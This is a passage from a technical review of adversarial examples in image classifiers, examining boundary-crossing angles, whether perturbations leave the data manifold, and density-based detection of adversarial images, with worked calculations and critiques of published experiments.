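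Bell is inconsistent about which paths are more oblique. Bell writes in one chapter, as in the joint paper, that adversarial paths come closer to a right angle, but later, when discussing the plot with the 4 and the 6, that shallow crossing angles occur especially on the way to adversarial images. That plot covers only one pair of paths, so it is weak evidence against the broader comparison.

Adversarial paths should meet the boundary closer to a right angle than lines between digits do, simply because they are shorter. The shortest perturbations that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found suggest a typical margin of about 1.35 for ordinary networks trained on MNIST. Suppose two digits are 10 apart and lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, each 1.35 from it. The line between them makes an angle of 74 degrees with the normal. If an attack starts at one of the digits and reaches the boundary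 after a distance of 2, its path makes an angle of 48 degrees with the normal. Any attack that finds a fairly short path will produce a smaller angle like this, whatever the network has learned.

### Why crossings are oblique

The two sets of measurements are compatible because the attacks have different objectives. SuperDeepFool searches for the smallest perturbation in L2 norm and repeatedly corrects its direction. An attack that follows the sign of the gradient limits the largest change to any pixel, and on a flat boundary with Gaussian weights, the best direction under that limit is about 37 degrees from the normal.

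Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also built an L-infinity version of their attack, which projects onto the sign of the normal instead of the normal itself, so by design it moves in a different direction from the normal. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, its median largest pixel change was 0.019 and 0.027, smaller than DeepFool's 0.031 and 0.043.

*Persistent Classification* explains the gradients differently. With more than two classes, two can tie for the highest probability at many levels, such as 0.4 each with 0.2 for a third class, or 0.34 each with 0.32 for the third. A gradient that involves all three classes is therefore not necessarily perpendicular to the boundary between the top two.

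The size of this effect depends on the third class. The usual training loss, called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability p_i that the network gives to the correct class i. When the network turns its scores into probabilities in the standard way, the gradient of this loss with respect to the input is

Σ p_k ∇f_k − ∇f_i,

where the sum runs over all classes k. With only two classes, both probabilities are 0.5 at the boundary, and the expression becomes ½(∇f_j − ∇f_i), which lies exactly along the normal. A third class adds its own gradient and changes the balance between the other two.

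Suppose the gradients of the three scores are equally long and mutually perpendicular. When the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss gradient is 19 degrees from the normal to the boundary. The angle grows to 29 degrees at 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, but is only 2 degrees at 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Under the same assumption, it stays below 45 degrees for any number of classes. The explanation therefore works only where a third class has a substantial probability, or where the score gradients differ greatly in length or point partly in the same direction. It also does not apply to the gradient of F = f_i − f_j, which is perpendicular to the boundary between i and j regardless of the other classes.

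Attacks can also overshoot the boundary or stop short of it. Rescaling DeepFool's perturbations to end at the boundary shortened them by 15% to 19% on four CIFAR-10 networks. Rescaling doesn't change a perturbation's direction, but it moves the point where the normal is measured. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite a theorem that if a network's gradient is continuous, then close enough to the boundary it is almost parallel to the normal at the nearest boundary point. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, whose gradient can jump from one flat piece of the boundary to the next.

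An attack that stops too early may find an adversarial example without finding a short perturbation. ALMA, an attack that runs for a fixed number of steps, produced perturbations with a median length of 1.26 after 1,000 steps on a robust MNIST network, and about four times that after 100 steps. If the boundary were flat, a perturbation of that greater length would be at least 75 degrees from the normal.

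Limits on pixel values can make even a perfect attack meet the boundary far from a right angle. Suppose four-fifths of the pixels in a digit are black, the boundary is flat and its normal has components of equal size. To follow the normal, the perturbation would have to darken about half of the black pixels, which is impossible. The shortest permissible perturbation that reaches the boundary leaves those pixels unchanged and so loses 40% of the normal's squared length. It makes an angle of about 39 degrees with the normal (the cosine is √0.6, or 0.77).

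Corners have a similar effect. If two flat pieces of boundary have normals 60 degrees apart and meet at an edge that juts out towards the input, the shortest perturbation may end on the edge, 30 degrees from both normals. A gradient taken just past the edge would be normal to only one piece, so the measured cosine would be 0.87. An estimate from many boundary points around the edge would mix both pieces, so it would depend on how the samples were split between them. The stated precision of 0.003 covers numerical error and does not rule out this problem.

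### What a measured angle says

If an L2 attack crosses the boundary at an oblique angle, it has not found the smallest perturbation, provided that the boundary is smooth at the crossing, no pixel limit interferes and the estimate of the normal is accurate. A perturbation that meets the boundary at a right angle may still not be the smallest, as the example of the circular region showed.

Errors in an attack's direction can make a network look more robust than it is. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Pooling raised the median margin from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 when measured with SuperDeepFool. Most of the apparent gain came from DeepFool finding worse perturbations for the network with pooling.

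The same problem affects measurements of the margin during training. Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to track the average margin while training networks on three image datasets. The margin jumped after the first pass through the data and then declined. If DeepFool's direction became less accurate during training, its perturbations increasingly overstated the margin, and the real decline was steeper than the measured one. If its direction became more accurate, part of the measured decline came from the improved attack rather than from a shrinking margin.

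Comparing networks under the same attack can help distinguish them, even though a right angle at the minimum provides no information about the network. DeepFool's cosine is 0.89 for LeNet and 0.14 for ResNet-18, which suggests that the gradient turns much more sharply near images in ResNet-18, the larger network, though differences in overshoot may also contribute to the gap.

*Persistent Classification* suggests that a network may be vulnerable because its boundary is oblique to the lines between test images. Bell goes further and conjectures that oblique crossings indicate sharp corners in the boundary. But the angle alone is no evidence of a corner, because a line can also cross a flat boundary obliquely.

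Lines between test images do not depend on an attack, and an oblique crossing there does mean that the margins are small compared with the distance between the images. A boundary tilted towards the data, as in Tanay and Griffin's explanation, would produce oblique crossings, but so can a boundary with no tilt. Suppose two classes differ by 2 along one direction and vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 1, along each of the other 783. The best boundary is perpendicular to the informative direction, but a line between two typical images of different classes crosses it at only about 3 degrees to the boundary, because most of the distance between the images is unrelated to their class.

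## Whether perturbations leave the data manifold more than chance predicts

Researchers make claims of different strengths about how perturbations relate to the data manifold. The weakest is that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, which is true of almost any altered image, including one with random noise added. A stronger claim is that perturbations are almost perpendicular to the manifold. Only the third claim, that perturbations are closer to perpendicular than random directions are, would reveal something about networks.

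### The chance baseline

Suppose images have n dimensions and the data manifold has d. By symmetry, the fraction of a random direction's squared length that lies in the manifold's tangent space is d/n on average. For a direction at angle θ to the normal space, this fraction is sin²θ.

With d = 30 and n = 3,072, the expected share is 0.98% and the angle is about 6 degrees. Haldar and colleagues' estimates of the data's dimension give typical angles of 3 to 6 degrees for CIFAR-10 and 7 to 13 degrees for MNIST.

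Dividing a perturbation's on-manifold share by d/n makes it more informative. The result is 1 for a typical random direction, 0 for a perturbation exactly perpendicular to the manifold, and n/d for one that lies entirely along it.

### Angles on two circles

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured the angle directly on artificial data. They drew 1,000 training points from each of two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3, and added extra input dimensions in which the data did not vary. They then attacked networks with the L2 version of the fast gradient method, which follows the gradient of the loss at the data point, and averaged the results over 20 training runs.

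They did not compare the angles with those of random directions, but the comparison is easy to calculate. The tangent space of a circle is a line, so a direction is within 10 degrees of the normal space if its component along that line is below sin 10°, or 0.17. In codimension c, a random direction's component along the line is typically 1/√(c + 1).

| Codimension | Perturbations within 10 degrees of the normal space | Random directions within 10 degrees (calculated) |
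| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

The perturbations were much closer to perpendicular to the data manifold than random directions in codimensions 1 and 10, and about as close in codimension 100. In codimension 500, 7% of the perturbations were more than 10 degrees from the normal space, compared with about 0.01% of random directions. The experiment supports the manifold claim when there are few extra dimensions, but not at the high codimensions that the theory is about.

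Even the result for codimension 1 has another explanation. The normal space at a point on a circle in the plane is the radial line, which is also the shortest way to the other circle. A network with an ideal boundary, a circle of radius 2 halfway between the classes, would have perturbations exactly perpendicular to the data and pointing straight at the other class. In higher codimensions, the normal space contains both this radial direction and the directions that leave the plane of the circles. The measured angle does not distinguish between them, although only the directions out of the plane are relevant to the idea that boundaries run close to the data where no training example constrains them.

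Another of their results suggests that the networks were also vulnerable in the extra dimensions. On average, robustness fell steadily as the codimension grew, which would be surprising if the attacks used only the radial direction. To be sure, we would need to know how each perturbation's length was divided between the radius and the extra dimensions.

Shamir and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments with a line of data in a square and a sheet of data in a cube. Both classes lay in the same line or sheet, so the way to the other class ran along the manifold. Arrows showing the gradient at each training point were still almost vertical. Only 1.5% of random directions in a cube are within 10 degrees of vertical, so this is a clear departure from chance. However, the paper shows the arrows only in pictures and gives no angles. The result is also the best evidence that training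 can produce boundaries almost parallel to the data, as in the second drawing described at the start.

### Attacks along and away from an estimated manifold

The manifold of real images is unknown, so Shamir and colleagues estimated it with autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and then reconstructs the image from the code. They slightly changed each number in an image's code and used the space spanned by the resulting changes in the reconstruction as the tangent space.

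They made L2 perturbations with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps within a length limit, and divided each perturbation's length by the length of its on-manifold part. In a second test, they confined the attack to the estimated tangent space or normal space and compared the perturbations with unrestricted ones. Unlike many papers on the subject, theirs includes a chance baseline, which is √(n/d) for the ratio in the first test.

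| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input dimensions | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of estimated manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Total length ÷ on-manifold length, by chance | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Total length ÷ on-manifold length, measured | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| On-manifold attack, relative to unrestricted attack | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Off-manifold attack, relative to unrestricted attack | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

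Squaring these ratios gives a rough comparison of the on-manifold shares, which were about 3.6 times the chance share for MNIST, 0.8 times for CIFAR-10 and 1.4 times for ImageNet. Only the CIFAR-10 perturbations left the estimated manifold more than random directions would. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can handle it, but they do not discuss the ImageNet result.

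Attacks along the manifold needed perturbations about four to six times as long as unrestricted attacks, but this is almost the same measurement as the share of an unrestricted perturbation that lies along the manifold. Suppose the difference F between the two class scores is linear near the image, with gradient g, and let g_T be the part of g in the tangent space. The unrestricted attack needs a length of |F|/‖g‖ and the on-manifold attack needs |F|/‖g_T‖, so the on-manifold attack is ‖g‖/‖g_T‖ times as long. That is also the ratio of total length to on-manifold length for a perturbation along g. The two measured rows agree closely, as this calculation predicts. It also predicts that off-manifold attacks need to be 2% to 4% longer than unrestricted ones, close to the measured 1% to 3%.

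The right comparison for the on-manifold attack is an attack confined to a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. By the √(n/m) rule described earlier, such an attack on MNIST would need a perturbation seven times as long as the unrestricted one. The on-manifold attack needed only 3.6 times the length, so the network was about twice as sensitive along the estimated manifold as in a random 16-dimensional subspace. On ImageNet, the network was slightly more sensitive along the manifold than in a random subspace, and on CIFAR-10 it was somewhat less sensitive.

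Shamir and colleagues also added only the on-manifold part of each perturbation to the image. This produced 8% of the full perturbation's effect on the class scores for MNIST, 4% for CIFAR-10 and 2% for ImageNet, and they concluded that the networks primarily used the off-manifold part. But if F were linear and the perturbation followed its gradient, the on-manifold part's share of the effect would equal its share of the perturbation's squared length, or about 7%, 3% and 3%. The small measured effects therefore add little to the evidence from the angles.

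The on-manifold parts looked meaningful, but the off-manifold parts were hard to interpret. When the attack caused an 8 to be classified as a 2, the on-manifold part darkened the strokes that close the loops. When it caused a plane to be classified as a ship, the on-manifold part turned the grass blue. These examples suggest that a small part of an ordinary perturbation moves the image towards the class it is mistaken for. Random noise projected onto the same tangent space would still be a useful comparison, because any combination of an autoencoder's directions may look somewhat like a change to the object.

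### Distance from the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how far adversarial examples lie from the data manifold. They built a dataset called FONTS, whose manifold is known because a program generates the images by drawing the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and then shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them. For each adversarial example, they kept the letter and font fixed and varied the six transformation parameters to find the closest image the program could generate.

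The closest image was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold was nearly equal to the length of the perturbation. Stutz and colleagues took this as a sign that perturbations leave the manifold almost perpendicularly. But a random perturbation in 784 dimensions would have only 6/784 of its squared length along a six-dimensional manifold, so its distance from the manifold would be 99.6% of its length, a difference too small to see in a histogram.

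For EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits, they approximated the manifold near each image by the subspace through that image and its 50 nearest neighbours. The distance from this subspace again roughly matched the perturbation's length, but chance alone predicts a distance of 97% of that length. The measurement can detect on-manifold changes, since adversarial examples made to stay on the manifold were clearly closer to the subspace. It therefore shows that ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold, but not that they lie farther from it than images with random noise of the same size.

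The type of attack also affects the comparison with chance. Stutz and colleagues mainly used an attack that limits the largest change to any pixel. On a flat boundary with Gaussian weights, the best perturbation under that limit has a cosine of 0.80 with the boundary normal, so about 36% of its squared length is perpendicular to the normal. If that part is spread evenly over all directions, it makes the perturbation look more like a random one, whatever the angle between the boundary and the manifold.

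### The argument from constant loss

Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect perturbations to be perpendicular to the manifold. Suppose the network has learned its task so well that its loss is constant on the manifold near an image. The gradient of the loss is then perpendicular to the manifold, for the same reason that the gradient of F is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so an attack that follows it starts by leaving the manifold at a right angle.

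The proof is correct for a loss that is exactly constant, but it doesn't extend to real losses, which are only nearly constant. With two classes, the loss for a correctly labelled image is log(1 + e^{−F}), where F is the score difference. If F rises from 10 to 12 along the manifold, the loss falls from 0.000045 to 0.000006, which is a tiny change in absolute terms. But the loss gradient, −∇F/(1 + e^F), is always parallel to ∇F. If F changes as steeply along the manifold as away from it, this gradient is at 45 degrees to the manifold, however small the loss.

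A low training loss therefore does not guarantee that perturbations are perpendicular to the data manifold. For that, the score must also change much more steeply off the manifold than along it. According to the dimpled manifold model, it does, but this needs to be confirmed by measurement.

### Adversarial examples that stay on the manifold

Networks also make errors on the manifold, as the experiment with concentric spheres showed. To look for such errors in images, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class. Each model had an encoder that turned an image into a short code and a decoder that turned codes back into images. The attack changed the code, within limits, until the classifier mislabelled the decoded image. Because each decoder was trained on only one class, the decoded image was supposed to keep its true class.

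This worked for letters, digits, pictures of clothing and photographs of faces, but these adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. They also involved larger and more recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Some of the images were probably not on the true manifold. For example, the model for FONTS produced a misshapen A, and many of the faces were unrealistic. The search that used the known manifold of FONTS avoids this problem, and it also found adversarial examples.

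The most useful evidence came from varying the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As test accuracy improved, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, and their success rate was closely related to test accuracy on FONTS and EMNIST. Without adversarial training, the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. This is stronger evidence than the distances for treating the two kinds of error separately, because extra data reduced the network's errors on the manifold but left it vulnerable to ordinary attacks. The result fits the idea that training does not constrain the boundary in regions away from the data. It also fits the feature explanation, since more data would not stop a network from using a faint pattern that actually predicts the class.

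### Splitting adversarial risk into two parts

The on-manifold part of a perturbation can be small but still necessary for the attack to succeed. Zhang and colleagues define four risks that can be used to describe this. The adversarial risk R_adv(ε) is the probability that an input has a wrongly classified point within distance ε. The in-manifold risk R_in(ε) counts only perturbations that stay on the manifold, and the normal risk R_nor(ε) counts only those perpendicular to it. Neither can exceed R_adv(ε). The standard risk R_std is the error rate without an attack.

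For a smooth manifold and a small enough ε, they prove an upper bound:

R_adv(ε) ≤ R_std + R_nor(ε) + R_in(2ε) + R_near(ε).

To see where the terms come from, suppose the network labels an input x correctly and a successful perturbation moves x to x′. Let x″ be the point on the manifold closest to x′. Since x is on the manifold and within ε of x′, x″ is also within ε of x′, and so within 2ε of x. If the network mislabels x″, then x has an on-manifold adversarial example within 2ε, and R_in(2ε) counts x. If the network labels x″ correctly, the step from x″ to x′ is a successful perpendicular perturbation, but it starts from x″ rather than x. The last term, R_near(ε), counts inputs that are safe from both restricted attacks but have such a vulnerable neighbour.

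The example at the start, in which the boundary dips towards a line segment of data at a few narrow places, shows that this term is necessary. With 20 dips and ε = 0.1, the in-manifold risk is zero and the normal risk is 5%, but the total risk is 100%. The paper's abstract describes a case in which both restricted risks are zero and the total risk is not, but the theorem proves only that the normal risk approaches zero as the number of dips grows. Another part of the paper rules out the abstract's case under its assumptions, because if R_nor(ε) is zero, the total risk is at most R_std + R_in(2ε).

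The example also shows that risk and angle measure different things. Away from the ends of the segment, every input has a successful perturbation within about 24 degrees of the perpendicular, but an exactly perpendicular perturbation fails for 95% of inputs. Image networks do not seem to behave this way. In Shamir and colleagues' experiments, attacks with no component along the estimated manifold succeeded with perturbations at most 3% longer than those of unrestricted attacks.

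Zhang and colleagues checked the bound on artificial data in two and three dimensions, where it was 1.8 to 3.6 times the actual risk for ordinarily trained networks. In the simplest test, the data lay along a circle whose left and right halves formed the two classes, with no gap between them. With ε = 0.1, any classifier that labels the circle correctly has an adversarial risk of at least 6%, because about that share of points can cross into the other half by moving along the circle. The measured risk was 7%, so nearly all of it was in-manifold. The tests do not show how much of the risk is in-manifold for photographs, where few images are likely to be so close to another class.

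### Errors in estimating the manifold

Measurements on real images depend on the quality of the estimated tangent space, and the available estimates are rough. Shamir and colleagues computed each tangent space at the autoencoder's reconstruction of an image. They report that the reconstruction was on average 2.1 away from the image itself for MNIST, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet, while the unrestricted perturbations had average lengths of only about 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15. By these figures, the CIFAR-10 reconstruction was about 26 times as far from the image as the adversarial example was. The paper also gives mean squared errors. If these are averages per input value, they imply distances of only 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9, which would still be longer than the perturbations for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

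If the manifold is flat, its tangent space is the same everywhere, so a distant reconstruction does no harm. How quickly the tangent space turns for real images is unknown. Curvature also affects nearest neighbours, because the line from an image to its neighbour is a chord of the manifold rather than a tangent. On a circle of radius 1, the chord to a point at distance 1 makes an angle of 30 degrees with the tangent.

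Researchers also partly choose the number of dimensions in the tangent space. An autoencoder with 128 numbers in its code gives a tangent space of at most 128 dimensions, and estimating the space from 50 neighbours gives at most 50, whatever the dimension of the data. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that the 128 dimensions they used may be too many. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they also trained each autoencoder on only two classes.

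Random errors in the tangent space pull the result towards chance. Suppose each estimated tangent direction is tilted by an angle φ towards a random direction in the normal space. The measured on-manifold share is then approximately

cos²φ × (true share) + sin²φ × (d/n).

At φ = 60 degrees, a perturbation exactly perpendicular to the true manifold would appear to have three-quarters of the chance share. The CIFAR-10 figure of 0.8 could therefore come from a poor estimate of the manifold and perpendicular perturbations, or from a good estimate and perturbations only slightly closer to perpendicular than chance. Random errors cannot make a perpendicular perturbation exceed the chance share, so they do not explain the figures of 3.6 for MNIST and 1.4 for ImageNet. Those figures count against the claim unless the autoencoders' errors tend to lie in the directions that attacks use.

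Autoencoders make systematic errors. They usually lose fine texture, so texture counts as off-manifold even though real photographs contain it. Shamir and colleagues attribute image compression mainly to the removal of high-frequency detail. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' blurring experiment depended heavily on such detail. Perturbations that alter it would count as off-manifold under an autoencoder, which may be why the CIFAR-10 perturbations had a smaller on-manifold share than chance predicts.

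### Tangent spaces from diffusion models

Diffusion models may give better estimates. These image generators learn to remove noise from images, and in doing so they learn the score, which is the gradient of the log density of noisy images. Just off the manifold, density rises most steeply towards the manifold, so the score points back along the normal space. *TCFG* (2025) summarises a theorem that the tangential part of the score becomes negligible compared with the normal part as the point gets closer to the data.

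A single score vector gives only one normal direction. To find them all, *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) uses the score's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the score changes when the image changes. Its eigenvalues are small in tangent directions and large in normal ones. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 along a flat manifold and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The score then changes at a rate of 1/0.1², or 100, in the normal directions and about 1 in the tangent directions. Counting the small eigenvalues also gives the dimension of the manifold. A researcher using an autoencoder has to choose that dimension in advance.

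*GeoEdit* (2026) estimates the tangent space without using the Jacobian. It makes many small random changes to a diffusion model's latent input, generates an image from each, and takes the main directions in which the images vary as the tangent space. It also proves an error bound that shrinks as the images vary more strongly along the manifold.

These methods were developed for editing and generating images. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) is more relevant because it compares a classifier's gradients with a tangent space taken from the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It studies model inversion, in which an attacker uses a classifier to reconstruct images like those it was trained on, and proposes that classifiers are more vulnerable when their gradients align with the tangent space. The gradient at an image is also the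 direction in which a small L2 attack starts, so the same comparison, with a chance baseline, would test the claim that adversarial perturbations leave the data manifold.

Diffusion models are also hard to use at the small distances that matter here. *Be Tangential to Manifold* warns that, without noise, the score is typically not well trained away from the manifold. Adding noise makes the score more reliable but blurs the manifold, because directions in which the data vary less than the noise begin to look perpendicular to it. Noise as long as a CIFAR-10 perturbation of length 0.3 would have a standard deviation of about 0.3/√3072, or 0.005, per input number, which is little more than one brightness level.

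### The design of a decisive test

The cleanest test would use images whose manifold is known exactly. One could train a classifier on images from a generative program and differentiate the program to obtain the tangent space. Stutz and colleagues' FONTS dataset already provides such images, but the share of the perturbations' squared length that lies in the tangent space still needs to be measured. With the letter and font fixed, the expected share for a random direction is 6/784, or 0.77%. The attack should minimise L2 length, and the perturbation's direction should be corrected, since DeepFool's perturbations can be far from the shortest.

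The classes in such a test should lie on a connected manifold, so that the path from one class to another runs along it. Otherwise a perturbation could be perpendicular to the manifold just because it points to the other class, as with the two circles. Repeating the test with the same images in larger input spaces would also help. If something other than chance keeps perturbations off the manifold, their on-manifold share should stay below d/n as n grows.

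Random directions are not a sufficient control for a convolutional network, because its design may favour some spatial patterns even before training. Researchers should also attack untrained copies of the network and measure the same share. If training moves the boundary beside the data, the share should fall during training. If the share is equally low at the start, the network's design or initial weights are the more likely cause.

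The data manifold of photographs is unknown, so researchers would first have to validate their estimate of its tangent space. Shifting a photograph by a fraction of a pixel gives another realistic photograph, so the change should lie almost entirely in the tangent space. If much of it falls in the estimated normal space, the estimate is not accurate enough to use on adversarial perturbations. Two methods with different weaknesses, such as an autoencoder and a diffusion model, should also agree on how much of each perturbation lies in the normal space for the same images.

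## Whether adversarial examples lie in regions of lower density

The claim that adversarial examples lie in regions of lower density is easier to test than the manifold claim, because it requires an estimate of how probable an image is but no tangent space. But the available estimates measure different things, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as interchangeable.

### How researchers estimate density

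Some generative models can compute the probability of any given image. PixelCNN does this by predicting each pixel value from the values before it, in reading order, and multiplying the predicted probabilities:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1}).

Because the product is extremely small, researchers report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by n. Less probable images have higher values. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) reports an average of 3.0 for CIFAR-10 test images. Small differences on this scale correspond to enormous differences in probability. A CIFAR-10 image with 4.5 bits per dimension is about 10^1387 times less probable than one with 3.0.

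Kernel density estimation estimates the density at a new point by placing a small bell-shaped bump on every training example and adding up the heights of the bumps at that point. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues applied it to the activity in a classifier's last hidden layer instead of to the pixels, so their estimate depends on the classifier as well as the data.

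Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the distance from a point gives eight times as many neighbours, the data around it are locally three-dimensional, because 2³ = 8. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k between a point and its k nearest neighbours:

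LID ≈ −1 / (average of log(r_i/r_k)).

A point with neighbours at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 has an estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.3, and a point with neighbours at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 has one of 9.1. Ma and colleagues expect adversarial examples to have high LID because their neighbours should come from several parts of the data manifold. However, LID does not measure density. In one of the paper's illustrations, two points have the same kernel density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but LID estimates of 1.53 and 4.36.

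The fourth estimate is a diffusion model's score s(x), the gradient of log density. It gives the change in density along a perturbation r without giving the density itself:

log p(x + r) − log p(x) = ∫₀¹ s(x + tr) · r dt.

The cosine between an adversarial perturbation r and −s(x), where the score s(x) is the gradient of the log density, would directly test whether the perturbation points toward lower density. For comparison, the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in magnitude. But score estimates are unreliable without added noise, and researchers have used diffusion models mainly to remove perturbations rather than to measure their direction.

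### Pixel likelihoods and random noise

Song and colleagues trained a PixelCNN on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, then used it to compute the likelihoods of adversarial examples made with four attacks on a ResNet. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The adversarial examples had systematically lower likelihoods than unaltered images, although the PixelCNN was trained without information about the ResNet or the attacks.

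To test a single image, Song and colleagues ranked its likelihood among those of the N training images. If T of them are no more probable than the new image, the p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). Unaltered test images had p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected, while the p-values of adversarial examples deviated clearly from that pattern. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples lie mainly in low-probability regions and fool classifiers because the training data don't cover those regions.

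Their own control experiment weakens this explanation by showing that low likelihood is not enough to make a classifier err. They changed each pixel value by a random whole number between −8 and 8. Of 10,000 test images, 175 had more than 4.5 bits per dimension before this change and 9,874 had more afterwards. Yet the ResNet still labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92.0% of the originals.

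Song and colleagues reply that a classifier can fit the data without being robust to noise. They describe a second classifier that gives the ResNet's label to images below 4.5 bits per dimension and guesses at random for the rest. It would label about 90.6% of unaltered images correctly but only 11.0% of noisy ones. The example shows that a classifier can behave arbitrarily in low-density regions without losing much accuracy on ordinary images. It doesn't explain why a real network misclassifies images with adversarial perturbations but correctly classifies images with noise.

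The drop in likelihood also seems to depend on the perturbation's length. The p-values were best at detecting attacks with large perturbations, a group that included random noise. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which search for short perturbations, were harder to detect. The noise had the same maximum change per pixel as the attacks, but its typical change was only 4.9 levels. A fast gradient sign perturbation changes nearly every pixel value by the full 8 levels, so the noise was about 61% as long under the L2 norm.

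A simple model shows why the comparison with noise of equal length matters. Suppose CIFAR-10 images are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 along each of the 30 dimensions of a flat manifold and 0.01 in every other direction. A perturbation with components r_i lowers the log density by an average of

½ Σ r_i²/σ_i²,

where σ_i is the standard deviation in direction i. For a perturbation of length 0.1, the average drop is 50 if it is exactly perpendicular to the manifold, 49.5 if its direction is random and 0.005 if it stays on the manifold. An adversarial perturbation could thus lower density by a factor of e⁵⁰ and still be almost indistinguishable from noise by this measure. A drop well beyond that of equally long noise would be more informative, because it would mean that the attack favours directions in which the data vary least.

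### Density in a network's features

Feinman and colleagues built a detector that combines kernel density with an estimate of the network's uncertainty, which they obtained by running the network repeatedly with random units switched off. They measured the detector by AUC, the probability that it gives a random adversarial example a higher score than a random harmless image. Guessing gives 50%. The detector reached 90% or more in some cases, even though the harmless images included noisy ones as well as clean ones.

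Ma and colleagues used a stricter comparison with noise. For four of their five attacks, they gave each noisy image a perturbation the same size as its adversarial counterpart's. For the fifth, JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels, they changed the same number of pixels at random. The table shows their AUC values for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Kernel density | Uncertainty | LID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
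| Fast gradient method | 64.9% | 70.5% | 82.4% |
| Iterative attack, stopped at first success | 68.4% | 81.6% | 82.5% |
| Iterative attack, 50 steps | 98.7% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| JSMA | 85.8% | 87.4% | 95.9% |
| Optimisation-based attack | 91.4% | 91.4% | 98.9% |

Kernel density detected some adversarial examples very well and others only slightly better than chance. Its AUC rose from 68% to 99% when the same iterative attack ran for a fixed 50 steps instead of stopping at the first misclassification. The distance an attack moves an example past the decision boundary therefore affects the example's apparent density as much as the choice of attack does.

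An uncertainty-based detector trained on the fast gradient method had an AUC of 2.65% on the 50-step attack, so it almost always ranked those adversarial examples as more normal than harmless images. Ma and colleagues suggest that the 50 steps move an image so far into the wrong class that the network becomes unusually certain. In the same test, kernel density still usually ranked the adversarial examples as less normal, with an AUC of 89.7%.

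These results show that adversarial examples have unusual features, but they are weaker evidence about the density of the images themselves. An adversarial perturbation has to change the last layers, since otherwise the label would stay the same, while noise of equal length hardly affects them. Comparing the two in feature space therefore partly measures how the network responds to each perturbation, even if both lower the image's density in pixel space equally.

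Ma and colleagues' measurements at different depths support this reading. On CIFAR-10, LID did not distinguish adversarial examples in the input or the convolutional layers, where the representation is closest to the image. It began to do so in the fully connected layers near the output and worked best in the final layer, where clean and noisy images had almost identical scores.

### Attacks that take the detector into account

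All these adversarial examples came from attacks that ignored density. Uesato and colleagues (2018) first confirmed in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that such attacks produce CIFAR-10 images with significantly lower PixelCNN likelihoods. They then gave the attacker access to the PixelCNN and found adversarial examples with higher likelihoods than the original images.

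This result contradicts the claim that adversarial examples must have low density, at least as PixelCNN measures it. Song and colleagues had expected exceptions to be hard to find, because the classifier and the generative model are trained separately and the directions that affect them should have little correlation. But directions with little correlation don't oppose each other, so in thousands of dimensions a short perturbation can have a component along both.

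Feature-based detectors had the same problem earlier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. Ma and colleagues report that kernel density became much less effective once the attacker took it into account. But when they attacked a detector that used LID from every layer, it caught all the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later overcame the LID detector in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

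Attacks often produce examples in low-density regions as a by-product, but an example can be misclassified without lying in one. An early attack by Biggio and colleagues relied on this possibility, favouring regions with many legitimate samples.

### Limits of likelihood

Likelihood is also a poor guide to whether an image comes from the data distribution. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that generative models trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A high likelihood therefore does not show that an adversarial example is a natural image.

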